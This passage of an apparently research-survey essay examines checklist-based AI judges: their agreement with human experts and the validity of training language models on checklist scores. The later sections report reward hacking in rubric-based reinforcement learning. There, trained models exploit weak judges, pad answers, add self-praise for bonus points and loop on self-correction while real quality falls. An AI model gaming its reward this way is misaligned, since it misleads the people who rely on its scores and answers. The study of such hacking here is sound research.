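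Chen and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They describe consistent grading as "necessary but not sufficient" for experts to endorse an item, and they note that their method cannot recover a dimension missing from the original list. They also select among the surviving items by how well each separates stronger systems from weaker ones. For one group of financial tasks, 49 items selected this way reached a target correlation that required 131 randomly chosen items. But the target is rank fidelity, which means matching the ranking produced by the larger pool of items, not human judgments of which system did better. The selection also assumes that one dominant ability underlies all the items. An item that generally stronger systems tend to fail, as might happen with brevity, is therefore treated as noise, even if users care about it.

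Having people grade the dropped items would show what the filter removes. If people can't agree on an item either, the wording is probably at fault and little is lost. If people agree on it but the AI judges don't, the item is clear enough, and the filter has discarded something that people can see and the judges can't. Han and Kim recommend a similar approach, using the judges' disagreement to find the doubtful clauses and a small set of human labels, or the annotators' original instructions, to decide what to do with them.

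## Do checklist judges match human ratings better than holistic judges do?

Researchers can have one model grade the same answers with and without a checklist, then compare both sets of grades with people's. This tests AI judges more directly than measuring their agreement with one another. The result depends heavily on which human grades the researchers use, because people can also rate an answer as a whole or work through a checklist, and the same experts can produce different rankings with the two methods.

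An early claim for checklists came from Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2024) in *TICKing All the Boxes*. In their method, TICK, a language model writes two to eight yes/no questions for each instruction and then uses them to evaluate a response. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, credit Cook and colleagues with showing that model-written checklists improve an AI judge's correlation with people. Their own trial of the TICK prompt had mixed results. Among six ways of writing checklists, it worked best for three of eight judges when they chose between two answers. For one judge giving scores, it was the worst option. (Furuhashi and colleagues left out the worked examples in the original prompt, which Cook and colleagues had not specified.)

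### A legal checklist built from reference answers

Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Pointwise Scores* that the scores from their checklist judge, DeCE, correlate at 0.78 with those of legal experts, compared with 0.35 for a judge that gives a single score. They used 224 questions about US law, each with a reference answer prepared by experts. The reference answers separate "Required Information" from "Helpful Information", such as supporting case law.

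DeCE checks an answer in two directions. For recall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turns the required information into a list of criteria, about four per question, and counts the share that the answer meets. For precision, it breaks the answer into separate claims and counts the share that the gold answer supports. The score F2 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ and gives recall more weight:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

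An answer with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.4 scores 0.67, while one with the figures reversed scores 0.44. Yu and colleagues weighted recall more heavily partly because gold answers to legal questions often omit valid authorities, which makes precision noisy. They also did so because DeCE's recall matched the experts better than its precision did, so the formula was somewhat tailored to the method.

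The single-score judge used the same model, read the same gold answer, and was told to penalise only missing required information. Access to the gold answer therefore can't explain the gap between 0.35 and 0.78. Two other methods that also had the gold answer help narrow down the cause.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark from 0 to 4 | – | – | 0.35 |
| GPTScore: one rating for precision, one for recall | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
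| RAGChecker: claims taken from both answers | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| DeCE | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

(Correlations with the experts' precision, recall and F2 scores. The single mark has only the comparison with F2.)

Splitting alone isn't enough, since RAGChecker splits both answers into claims and barely beats the single mark. DeCE is also no better than GPTScore on precision. Its advantage is in recall, where it checks a short list of what the gold answer marks as essential, and where the experts also judged whether the answer met each criterion. The gain seems to depend on turning the reference answer into the right list. Yu and colleagues did not test DeCE without a gold answer, or a holistic judge that reads the extracted list and gives one mark, which was the design that did best in the training experiment of Gunjal and colleagues. We therefore can't tell from their results exactly how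 much of the gain comes from the reference and how much from the splitting.

The type of human grade may matter even more. DeCE's correlation of 0.78 and the single-score judge's 0.35 are with experts' item-based F2 scores for 100 answers, from five models on 20 questions. The experts also gave overall marks from 0 to 4 to GPT-4o's answers to the full set of questions. The single-score judge matched those marks better, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.46 for DeCE. The two comparisons use different answers, so their correlations aren't directly comparable, but in each comparison the method that matched the experts better used the same grading format they did.

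In *Thomson* (2026), DeCE's developers repeat the 0.78 figure and claim that their method closes most of the gap between a naive AI judge and human experts. The size of that gap depends on how well two experts agree on the same answer, which Yu and colleagues couldn't measure because they had only one expert grade each answer.

The method is also limited by its gold answers. Legal experts reviewed all 979 generated criteria and changed 12% of them. One criterion required an answer to cite either of two named cases, and the reviewer added "or another relevant case". Without that edit, an answer citing a different valid precedent would have failed that criterion.

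### Why the human target matters

Experts can grade an answer item by item with a checklist or rate it as a whole, and an AI judge can be compared with either kind of grade. Matching the experts' checklist verdicts, or a score calculated from them, shows that the judge can replace people at filling in the checklist. It doesn't show that the completed checklist agrees with people's overall ratings, because neither the judge's nor the experts' checklist grades reflect anything the checklist leaves out.

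The arithmetic of correlations leaves a lot of room between the two. Let $r_{ST}$ be the correlation between the AI judge's summed score and people's summed score, and $r_{TH}$ the correlation between people's summed score and their overall ratings. The correlation between the judge's summed score and people's overall ratings, $r_{SH}$, must then lie in the range

$$r_{ST}\,r_{TH} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{ST}^2)(1-r_{TH}^2)}$$

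Suppose a judge's checklist scores correlate at 0.78 with scores from people's item verdicts ($r_{ST}$), as DeCE's do, and the scores from people's verdicts correlate at 0.5 with people's overall ratings ($r_{TH}$), a figure invented for illustration. The correlation between the judge's scores and the overall ratings ($r_{SH}$) could then be anything from −0.15 to 0.93. Even if the judge copied people's item verdicts perfectly, its scores would correlate with their overall ratings at only 0.5.

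### InFoBench: the same experts use both methods

Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) collected checklist and holistic grades from the same people for *InFoBench*, a benchmark of 500 instructions and 2,250 yes/no questions about whether a response follows them. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. It has eight questions, and a response fails the one about length if even one review runs to two sentences.

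The benchmark's score, the "decomposed requirements following ratio" (DRFR), is the share of requirements met, pooled across instructions as on *Prosa*. For a single response, it is the unweighted summed score.

Three experts in language processing graded 250 responses, which five models had written to 50 instructions. They rated each response from 1 to 5 before answering the checklist questions, so that the questions would not influence the overall rating. For every pair of responses to the same instruction, Qin and colleagues then recorded which one each expert preferred, or whether the two tied. Agreement among the experts (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.284 with the overall ratings and 0.532 with the checklist scores, so using a checklist made people more consistent too. The checklist scores are also easier for an AI judge to match, because they probably contain less random error.

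The AI judge was the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which answered the questions but gave no overall ratings. It agreed with the experts' majority on 89% of the questions, compared with 84% for crowd workers. Agreement was lower when item scores were used to compare whole responses. GPT-4's scores gave the same result as the experts' for 59% of the pairs and reversed the order for 3%. In the remaining 38%, either GPT-4 or the experts had a tie where the other had a winner. A typical instruction has only four or five questions, so one wrong answer can easily create or break a tie.

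Some of GPT-4's errors may have occurred because the prompt contained the response and the question but not the instruction, which Qin and colleagues assumed the questions covered. When a model was asked to write an eviction notice and merely repeated the request, GPT-4 judged that the notice included the tenant's name. A holistic judge that reads the instruction is more likely to detect that the model never wrote the notice.

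### Matching the experts' overall ratings

Huynh and colleagues used these 250 responses to compare AI judges with both human targets. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which reflects how often two sets of grades put pairs of responses in the same order. They first compared the experts' overall ratings with the same experts' item scores, and the tau was only 0.534.

A checklist judge that matched the experts' majority verdict on every question would therefore also reach a tau of just 0.534 with the overall ratings, while GPT-4o reached 0.536 without a checklist. The comparison slightly favours GPT-4o because Huynh and colleagues averaged its possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, which produces decimals and hardly any ties. The experts' item scores have many ties, which limit how high tau can go. Even so, better item grading alone would leave a checklist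 judge little room to beat a plain holistic judge at matching the overall ratings.

| AI judge | Human target | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | overall ratings | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Holistic, with three examples | overall ratings | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Checklist, one call per item | overall ratings | 0.474 | 0.421 |
| Checklist, one call per item, with examples | overall ratings | 0.459 | 0.424 |
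| Checklist, one call for all items | overall ratings | 0.340 | 0.183 |
| Checklist, one call per item | item verdicts | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Checklist, one call for all items | item verdicts | 0.167 | 0.166 |

The holistic judge matches the overall human ratings more closely than the checklist judge does with both models, with or without examples. Huynh and colleagues did not test these particular differences for significance, and a sample of 250 responses to 50 instructions is small, but the results show no advantage for the checklist.

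Their discussion contrasts the holistic judge's 0.536 with 0.167 for the checklist. Most of that gap comes from grading all the items in one call, which made the judges answer yes far too often. With a call per item, the 0.167 becomes 0.464. Even this figure may not be comparable with 0.536. If Huynh and colleagues calculated it over single yes/no verdicts, which their description leaves unclear, then ties among the human verdicts cap it. When people say yes to a share $p$ of the items and the judge's scores have no ties, the highest possible tau is

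$$\sqrt{2p(1-p)}$$

The maximum is 0.71 if people say yes half the time and 0.57 if they say yes 80% of the time, so a value of 0.464 could be close to the maximum.

Qin and colleagues asked the questions one after another in the same conversation, with the earlier answers still visible. They found this worked better than either separate calls or a single list, but they give no figures. Huynh and colleagues didn't test this method, so a checklist judge may be able to do better than it does with separate calls.

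### Essays and the strict combining rule

Huynh and colleagues ran a similar comparison on three school essay tasks. One group of human raters had given each essay an overall mark, and another had marked four or five traits, such as organisation and word choice. Because the traits have graded scales instead of yes/no items, the comparison tests whether splitting a grade into parts helps, separately from any effect of the yes/no format.

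| Essay task | Judge | Overall mark | Traits in one call | Traits in separate calls | Separate calls, with examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 0.437 | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.535 |
| 1 | Llama | 0.576 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.520 |
| 4 | GPT-4o | 0.695 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.675 |
| 4 | Llama | 0.700 | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
| 6 | GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.582 | 0.575 | 0.620 |
| 6 | Llama | 0.666 | 0.573 | 0.613 | 0.625 |

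(Kendall's tau. The first column of figures compares overall marks with people's overall marks, using the full set of example essays. The others compare trait marks with people's trait marks, averaged over the traits.)

Only GPT-4o on the first task matches human ratings clearly better on traits than on overall marks. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the overall guidance for this task was unusually complex. Llama performed much better with the same guidance, so scoring by trait may have helped GPT-4o because it was applying the overall guidance poorly.

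Examples and context account for most of GPT-4o's gain on that task. The examples came from essays on the same topic, marked on the same scale. Adding them with the context improved GPT-4o's agreement on every trait in all three tasks, but significantly lowered Llama's agreement on three of the five traits in the first task. On InFoBench, the examples were responses to other instructions, paired with other questions, and they did little to improve checklist grading.

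Holistic judges can benefit from examples too. The original essay guidance included 10 to 18 examples. Cutting them to three lowered GPT-4o's tau from 0.437 to 0.387 on the first task and from 0.695 to 0.687 on the fourth. On the sixth task, where the examples had no explanations, tau rose from 0.629 to 0.644. Comparing a checklist that has good examples with a holistic prompt that has none would therefore give the checklist an unfair advantage.

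Huynh and colleagues had to combine the trait marks to compare them with people's overall marks. They used Pareto dominance, which ranks one essay above another only if it is at least as good on every trait and better on at least one. Most people would prefer an essay with marks of 5, 5, 5 and 3 to one with 3, 3, 3 and 4, but the rule doesn't rank them. If five traits varied independently and never tied, the rule could rank only one pair in sixteen. Real essays that do well on one trait tend to do well on the others, so the actual share will be higher.

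Under this rule, GPT-4o's separate trait marks have a tau of 0.279 with people's overall marks on the first task, or 0.401 with examples and context. Its overall marks reach 0.437. On the other two tasks, the trait marks with examples and context reach 0.682 and 0.644, close to the 0.695 and 0.629 for overall marks. For overall marks on the first task, raters are told to ignore spelling, punctuation and grammar, but one of the task's five traits, "conventions", covers such errors, so an essay that is better on the other four traits can fail to dominate because of its spelling.

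The rule probably also penalises the AI judge more than it would a person. The judge gives decimal marks for traits, so a difference of 0.01 on one trait is enough to block a ranking. People give whole-number marks, which often tie, and ties don't block a ranking. Huynh and colleagues chose the rule because the overall and trait guidance cover different qualities and they didn't want to invent weights. They describe the result as a lower bound on agreement. They didn't also try a plain average of the traits, so it is unknown how much the rule lowered agreement.

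### Using a checklist only when the judge wavers

A checklist may not help with answers that a judge already grades well. Furuhashi and colleagues had each judge grade every answer ten times without a checklist, and introduced one only where the grades varied by more than a set amount. The judge then marks each item as yes, no or not applicable, and gives its own final verdict instead of adding up the items by formula. The study therefore tests checklists as preparation for a holistic verdict.

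They used 885 pairs of answers from LLMBar, a benchmark in which people have chosen the better answer, and the overall ratings of the 250 InFoBench responses. They tested six ways of writing checklists with eight judges, which gave 48 comparisons on each dataset. On LLMBar, selective use made a significant difference in 20 comparisons. Six of these were with GPT-4o, six with Gemma 2 9B, five with Qwen2.5 7B and three with Qwen2.5 32B. The other four judges showed no significant difference with any checklist. They included the larger Gemma 2 27B, so size doesn't explain the pattern. On the InFoBench ratings, none of the 48 comparisons showed a significant difference.

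The two datasets differ in more than whether they use pairwise judgments or scores, so the results don't establish that checklists help only with pairwise judgments. Some LLMBar pairs were designed to mislead AI judges, and a checklist can direct a judge's attention back to what the instruction asked for. The human judgments are also more consistent in LLMBar, where people agree on more than 90% of the choices. In InFoBench, the correlation among the experts' overall ratings is 0.353 on the easy instructions and 0.519 on the hard ones. Ratings that noisy make it difficult to detect an improvement in the judge.

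Furuhashi and colleagues also took checklists that had moved Qwen2.5 7B's grades away from people's and removed one item at a time to find which items were responsible. On both datasets, about 40% of the removals brought the grades closer to people's. This is weak evidence against the removed items, because about half of the removals would appear to help if removing an item only added noise. The evidence is weaker still because checklists chosen for bad results tend to look better when the judge grades again.

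Of the 204 items whose removal helped most, Furuhashi and colleagues considered 177 reasonable questions to ask, and 77% of those overlapped with criteria that people had written. They take this as a sign that people's overall ratings are partly subjective and inconsistent. There are at least two other explanations. A small model may answer a good question badly, especially if it has to count words. Or the item may be a real requirement that people give little weight when they rate the whole response. In that case, including it would bring a checklist judge closer to people's item scores and further from their overall ratings.

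### When a checklist brings a judge closer to people

The large gain in DeCE depends on a list of essential points taken from an expert's answer and on human grades that follow a similar list. Checklists have most clearly improved agreement with people's broader ratings for judges that needed help. CheckEval helped a small Llama model far more than it helped GPT-4 Turbo. The LLMBar gains fit this pattern, since Furuhashi and colleagues introduced a checklist only where the judge was inconsistent. Capable judges can also need help, as GPT-4o did on those pairs.

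Poor execution can hide any benefit of a checklist. On InFoBench, asking all the questions in one call lowered agreement with human ratings far more than any choice of examples raised it. A rule for combining results can similarly reduce agreement if it lets one minor trait block a ranking.

Neither method can closely match human raters who disagree with one another. Huynh and colleagues compared GPT-4o's holistic ratings with those of three InFoBench experts and found a tau of 0.792 on responses where all three experts gave the same overall rating. Tau fell to 0.559 where two experts agreed and to 0.220 where all three differed. Responses that experts disagree on are probably also harder to grade, so noise in the human ratings wouldn't account for the whole drop.

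A developer can reasonably check an AI judge against experts' verdicts on each checklist item to learn whether legal answers cover the required statutes. Predicting which answer a lawyer would rather use requires overall ratings, preferably collected before the lawyers see the checklist, as Qin and colleagues did with their experts.

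## If training on checklists improves instruction following, does that show the checklists are valid?

Developers can also judge a checklist by training a model on the summed scores and testing whether the model improves. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites such experiments to support its claim that checklist items "consistently" outperform reward models, which learn from preference data to give each answer a single score. How strongly an improvement supports the checklist depends on how the test was scored, because a model can learn to satisfy checklists without getting better in other ways.

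### How a checklist becomes a training signal

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) started with 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with language models. Four small models of different sizes answered each instruction. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read their answers, wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the items include whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete.

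The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two answers to each instruction. The 72B model scored every answer on every item from 0 to 100, and Viswanathan and colleagues averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. For items that a program could check exactly, such as a required keyword, they averaged the program's result (0 or 100) with the judge's score. Each answer's overall score was a weighted average of its item scores. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization, a standard method that makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

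In early runs, the model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added one item to every checklist, with the full weight of 100. This item is close to a small holistic judgment, since it asks whether the answer addresses the request directly, without irrelevant material, and suits the context.

Gunjal and colleagues use no preference pairs. In their experiments, Qwen2.5-7B writes 16 answers to each medical or scientific question, and the judge gives each answer a reward $R_i$. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares that reward with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group:

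$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If four answers score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, their $A_i$ values are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Lowering all four scores by 0.3 would leave these values unchanged, so only score differences between answers to the same question affect training.

### The gains, by scoring method

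The most informative baseline in Viswanathan and colleagues' study is a holistic judge. It uses the same 72B model and a nearly identical prompt, and is also sampled 25 times, but it gives one score from 0 to 100 without a checklist. They also trained with existing reward models, including Skywork, one of the leading ones at the time.

| Test | What decides the score | Before training | Trained on holistic judge | Trained on Skywork | Trained on checklist judge |
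|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench | item lists | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | item lists | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| IFEval, loose | programs | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 77.3 |
| IFEval, strict | programs | 72.5 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 72.6 |
| Arena-Hard | pairwise AI judge | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | pairwise AI judge | 42.8 | 44.4 | 50.3 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval | pairwise AI judge | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |
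| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | pairwise AI judge | 36.2 | 33.4 | 41.5 | 37.1 |

(Percentages. The FollowBench figure is the share of answers that meet every constraint. The IFEval figures count whole prompts.)

Training on the checklist judge beats training on the holistic judge in every row. The list evidently gave the model useful information that the same judge's overall scores did not. One example may show why. The holistic judge gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and a string of nonsense in several languages, while the checklist judge gave them 95 and 0. The programs also helped, but they weren't the whole reason, since the trained model still reached 73.8 on FollowBench without them.

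The checklist judge beats Skywork when scoring uses item lists and programs, but Skywork wins in all four pairwise rows. "Consistently" is therefore too strong, even for a paper that the survey cites in support.

IFEval, which checks answers with programs, is the most independent test of instruction following here, and the gain on it is small. Scores rose 2.3 points on the loose version, which tidies up an answer before checking it, and 0.1 on the strict version. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute slight differences on IFEval to noise. Programs also scored some of the training items, so IFEval resembles part of the training.

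The results were different when training started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Its average on IFEval rose from 38.7 to 46.2 and its InFoBench score from 74.8 to 80.5. But its Arena-Hard score barely changed (19.6 to 19.4), and its style-adjusted Arena-Hard score fell from 24.1 to 21.6.

Gunjal and colleagues report that their implicit design, compared with holistic judges without the list, produced gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, which uses item lists, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key. These figures don't apply to the summed score. They are also relative, so for a baseline that answers 35% of the questions correctly (an invented figure), a 7% gain would be about 2.5 percentage points.

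None of the gains in either paper comes from human raters.

### The circularity argument

A model trained on lists and tested on lists may have learned only what earns points on lists. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Leave out the noise, and let the bias $B$ include whatever the list overlooks or overvalues. The change in the training score is then

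$$\Delta S = \Delta Q + \Delta B$$

and the change in a test score is $\Delta T = \Delta Q + \Delta B'$, where $Q$ is true quality and $B'$ is the test's own bias. If both scores give credit for the same padding, $B'$ rises along with $B$, and the test score can rise even if quality doesn't.

In Viswanathan and colleagues' results, InFoBench, which is scored with lists, did not show an important difference between two kinds of training list. They also trained a model on simpler lists, which the 72B model wrote from the instruction without seeing any answers. The model trained on the simpler lists scored 84.3 on InFoBench, about the same as the 84.1 with the better lists. But on the strict version of IFEval it fell to 69.5, below its score before training, and it gained only 1.4 points on FollowBench, compared with 3.9 with the better lists.

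Circularity matters less when the checklist items are what the user asked for. If someone asks for ten hotel reviews, counting the reviews checks part of the task itself, so a model that learns to write ten has improved, even if the checklist omits other things. Circularity is a more serious problem for medical advice or general helpfulness, where the checklist is someone's guess at what a good answer contains.

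Checklist training has improved scores on tests that don't use checklists for grading. The model that Viswanathan and colleagues trained on checklists gained 3.3 points on Arena-Hard and 5.6 after adjustment for style, so fancier formatting doesn't explain that result. On AlpacaEval, adjusting for length cuts the gain from 2.7 points to 0.9, which suggests that longer answers account for much of it.

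A pairwise AI judge may also share the biases of the judge used in training. To test what happens when a model exploits a known bias, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. After training with the self-praise bonus, one model scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without any bonus. On Arena-Hard, however, it scored 10.5 and the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pairwise judge preferred the same habits. Whatever the cause, a gain of two or three points on Arena-Hard is weak evidence of better answers, because training a model to praise itself can produce a gain of that size.

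### When the score rises and quality falls

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways a model can raise its summed score without improving. It can exploit the judge's mistakes or gaps in the checklist. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific checklists, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same items but had no influence on training.

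Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share, by weight, of the items the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel judges. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The most common mistake, in about a third of cases, was to pass an item with several requirements when the answer met only some of them. Both judges made a similar mix of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

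The weak judge's mistakes also affected results on an outside test, HealthBench. The model trained with that judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain, while its training score kept rising. The model trained with the stronger judge finished at 0.316, close to its best score.

A better judge therefore prevents much of the damage from grading mistakes, but it can't enforce a requirement that isn't on the checklist. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with the stronger judge against the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklists, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for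 conciseness. Its answers had grown to 2.8 times their original length.

The likely explanation is that the lists mostly gave points for including things. In a sample of 12,956 items, those requiring certain content, disclaimers or formatting carried 90.2% of the weight, while those checking that claims were true or that something was absent carried only 8.6%. List writers can name the facts an answer should mention, but they can't anticipate every false or irrelevant thing it might add.

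Penalty items don't necessarily help. Gunjal and colleagues' lists include "pitfall" items with negative weights, but their instructions for medical lists say to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". Penalizing a response for not mentioning something also rewards adding content. Removing the pitfall items left their model's HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%.

The 78.4% needs some caution, though. The panel without checklists was still working from written guidance. It was told to score conciseness and relevance, and to rank an answer that lists many things and gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. <br>

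That guidance describes almost exactly the fault that training produced, so some of the preference for the untrained model may come from the prompt. The experiment shows that AI judges reverse their preference when they stop using the list. No people compared the two models' answers, so it doesn't show which preference doctors or patients would share.

The model trained with the stronger judge improved on HealthBench even though the panel preferred the untrained model's answers overall, which weakens the case for treating HealthBench as an independent check. HealthBench's checklists also put 76% of their weight on things an answer should contain. Gunjal (a co-author of both papers) and colleagues reported their 31% gain on the same benchmark, so it could have come with a similar loss of conciseness or accuracy.

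### Remedies

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence and tried to reduce it. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade answers to benchmark questions every 20 steps. On a hard subset of HealthBench, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. On ResearchQA, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

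Their remedy removes a random share of the items from the reward at each training step. All 16 answers to a prompt face the same shortened list, so their scores remain comparable. Let $w_k\delta_k$ be an answer's lead over its group's average on item $k$, in weighted points. If each item drops out with probability $f$, the variance of the answer's total lead is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k (w_k\delta_k)^2$$

Two answers could each lead by 1 point on the full list, the first through a single item and the second through 0.1 on each of ten items. If half the items are dropped at random, both lead by 0.5 on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. A trick that satisfies one item therefore earns a much less dependable reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it is the mechanism.

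Dropping about half the checklist items raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical test and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA. Scores still declined, but more slowly, and the ResearchQA score fell 16.4 points from its peak. On the medical test, dropping 60% of the items gave a worse result than dropping none. Both judges graded with checklists, so the experiment can reveal the weak judge's mistakes but not what the checklists leave out.

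Stopping early might work nearly as well as dropout. The best medical score during training was 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with it, so a developer who stopped the ordinary run near step 240 would have beaten the late average of the dropout run. However, the training score doesn't show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the checklist, and they measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the checklist is removed. In all four main runs, this drop was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

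Another approach keeps the checklist from overriding a more trustworthy measure. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics problems with known answers in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*. A model trained on summed checklist scores got caught in loops of self-correction in 48.1% of its attempts at AIME 2025, a competition exam, because visible re-checking earned points. When they instead credited each item to a particular step of the reasoning and calculated the reward for a correct final answer separately, looping fell to 26.5%, and average accuracy over six benchmarks rose by 3.57 points for the 8B model. This method requires an answer key, which the tasks that most need a checklist rarely have. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in the checklist before training.

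### What a training gain says about validity

Improvement after training on checklists is weak evidence that the checklists are valid. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models improved substantially after training on spurious rewards. Comparing checklists with another reward provides better evidence. In Viswanathan and colleagues' study, training with a holistic judge mostly made the model worse, so the improvement with checklists came from something in the checklist method and not from additional training alone.

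Even a well-controlled gain from training supports using the score only to compare one model's answers to the same prompt, because that is how training uses it. A benchmark compares different models across many prompts, and a hospital might want to know whether an answer is good enough to send to a patient. Adding 0.3 to every score on one prompt would have no effect on training, but it could let unsafe answers pass the hospital's threshold.

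A judge can also agree with preference labels more often than another judge does and still give worse training results. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with preference labels, Skywork picked the preferred answer in 89.9% of the difficult chat pairs and 93.0% of the safety pairs, compared with 80.7% and 71.4% for the checklist judge. Yet training on Skywork lowered the FollowBench score, while training on the checklist judge raised it. If training gains measured validity, the checklist score would be more valid than Skywork's based on FollowBench, but less valid based on Arena-Hard.

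A score can also lose validity during a single training run. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, the two judges' scores rose together until about step 240 and then diverged. The checklists and the training judge hadn't changed, but the model's answers had, so agreement with human ratings before training doesn't guarantee agreement afterwards. Developers need new human ratings of the trained model's answers if they want to evaluate it with the same checklist judge.

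## Can a checklist miss coherence or judgment in context?

The medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained learned to satisfy more checklist items, while its answers became longer, less relevant and less accurate in the view of their judges. A developer might respond by adding items for relevance and accuracy. Critics of itemized grading doubt that this can work in general. They argue that quality doesn't divide into items, so even a carefully written list will give full marks to some poor answers. The argument comes from people who grade students, and it runs roughly as follows:

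1. Some qualities, such as coherence, belong to a text as a whole and not to any of its parts.
2. Some considerations become relevant only when a grader reads a particular answer.
3. A list fixed in advance directs the grader's attention to what it names, and the formula uses only the verdicts on those items.
4. Therefore an answer can satisfy every item and still be poor.

Premise 3 does most of the work. Whatever formula $f$ combines the verdicts, the score depends on nothing else:

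$$S = f(v_1, v_2, \dots, v_n)$$

If two answers get the same verdict on every checklist item, they get the same score, even if one is much better. Changing the weights or accounting for interactions between items can't separate them. Separating them requires a new item or a judgment from outside the list.

One example is enough to prove that a checklist can miss coherence or judgment in context, but it doesn't show whether this happens often enough to matter.

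### What experienced markers notice

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that preset criteria can miss the overall quality of university work with no single correct answer, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations. Experienced markers sometimes judge a piece of work brilliant although it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre although it does well on all of them. Sadler discussed these cases with academics but doesn't estimate how common they are.

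Part of Sadler's explanation is that every list of criteria is a sample of the possible ones. Published lists for written work usually have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from such lists and could have added more. Sometimes a marker can name the missing criterion that decided the verdict. Using it would break the promise to students that only the announced criteria count, so the marker has to either ignore it or use it without saying so. In other cases, experts recognise a quality that nobody can put into words, so it can't go on any list.

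Developers of AI judges have made no such promise, so they can add a criterion when they discover it, provided they regrade the earlier answers with the new list. This part of the problem is therefore less serious for them than for a university.

Sadler also limits his own argument by excluding tasks where a few criteria cover everything that quality means, such as a technical solution that only has to work, run efficiently and handle difficult cases. Much of InFoBench, where the items come from the user's own instruction, is close to this kind of task.

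A more basic problem is that the argument depends on the overall verdict being right whenever it conflicts with the criteria. A marker who finds a piece mediocre even though it meets every criterion may have noticed a real fault, or may just dislike the style. Sadler concedes that only other subjective judgments can check a holistic one. The discrepancy shows that the two methods measure different things, but not that the holistic one is right.

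According to Sadler, many markers settle on an overall grade and then adjust the marks for each criterion until the total agrees. Experts' item scores may therefore already reflect their overall impression, which would make a checklist look more complete than it is. The InFoBench experts could have made such adjustments because they gave their overall ratings first, but their item scores matched those ratings only moderately. Questions about explicit requirements probably leave little room for adjustment.

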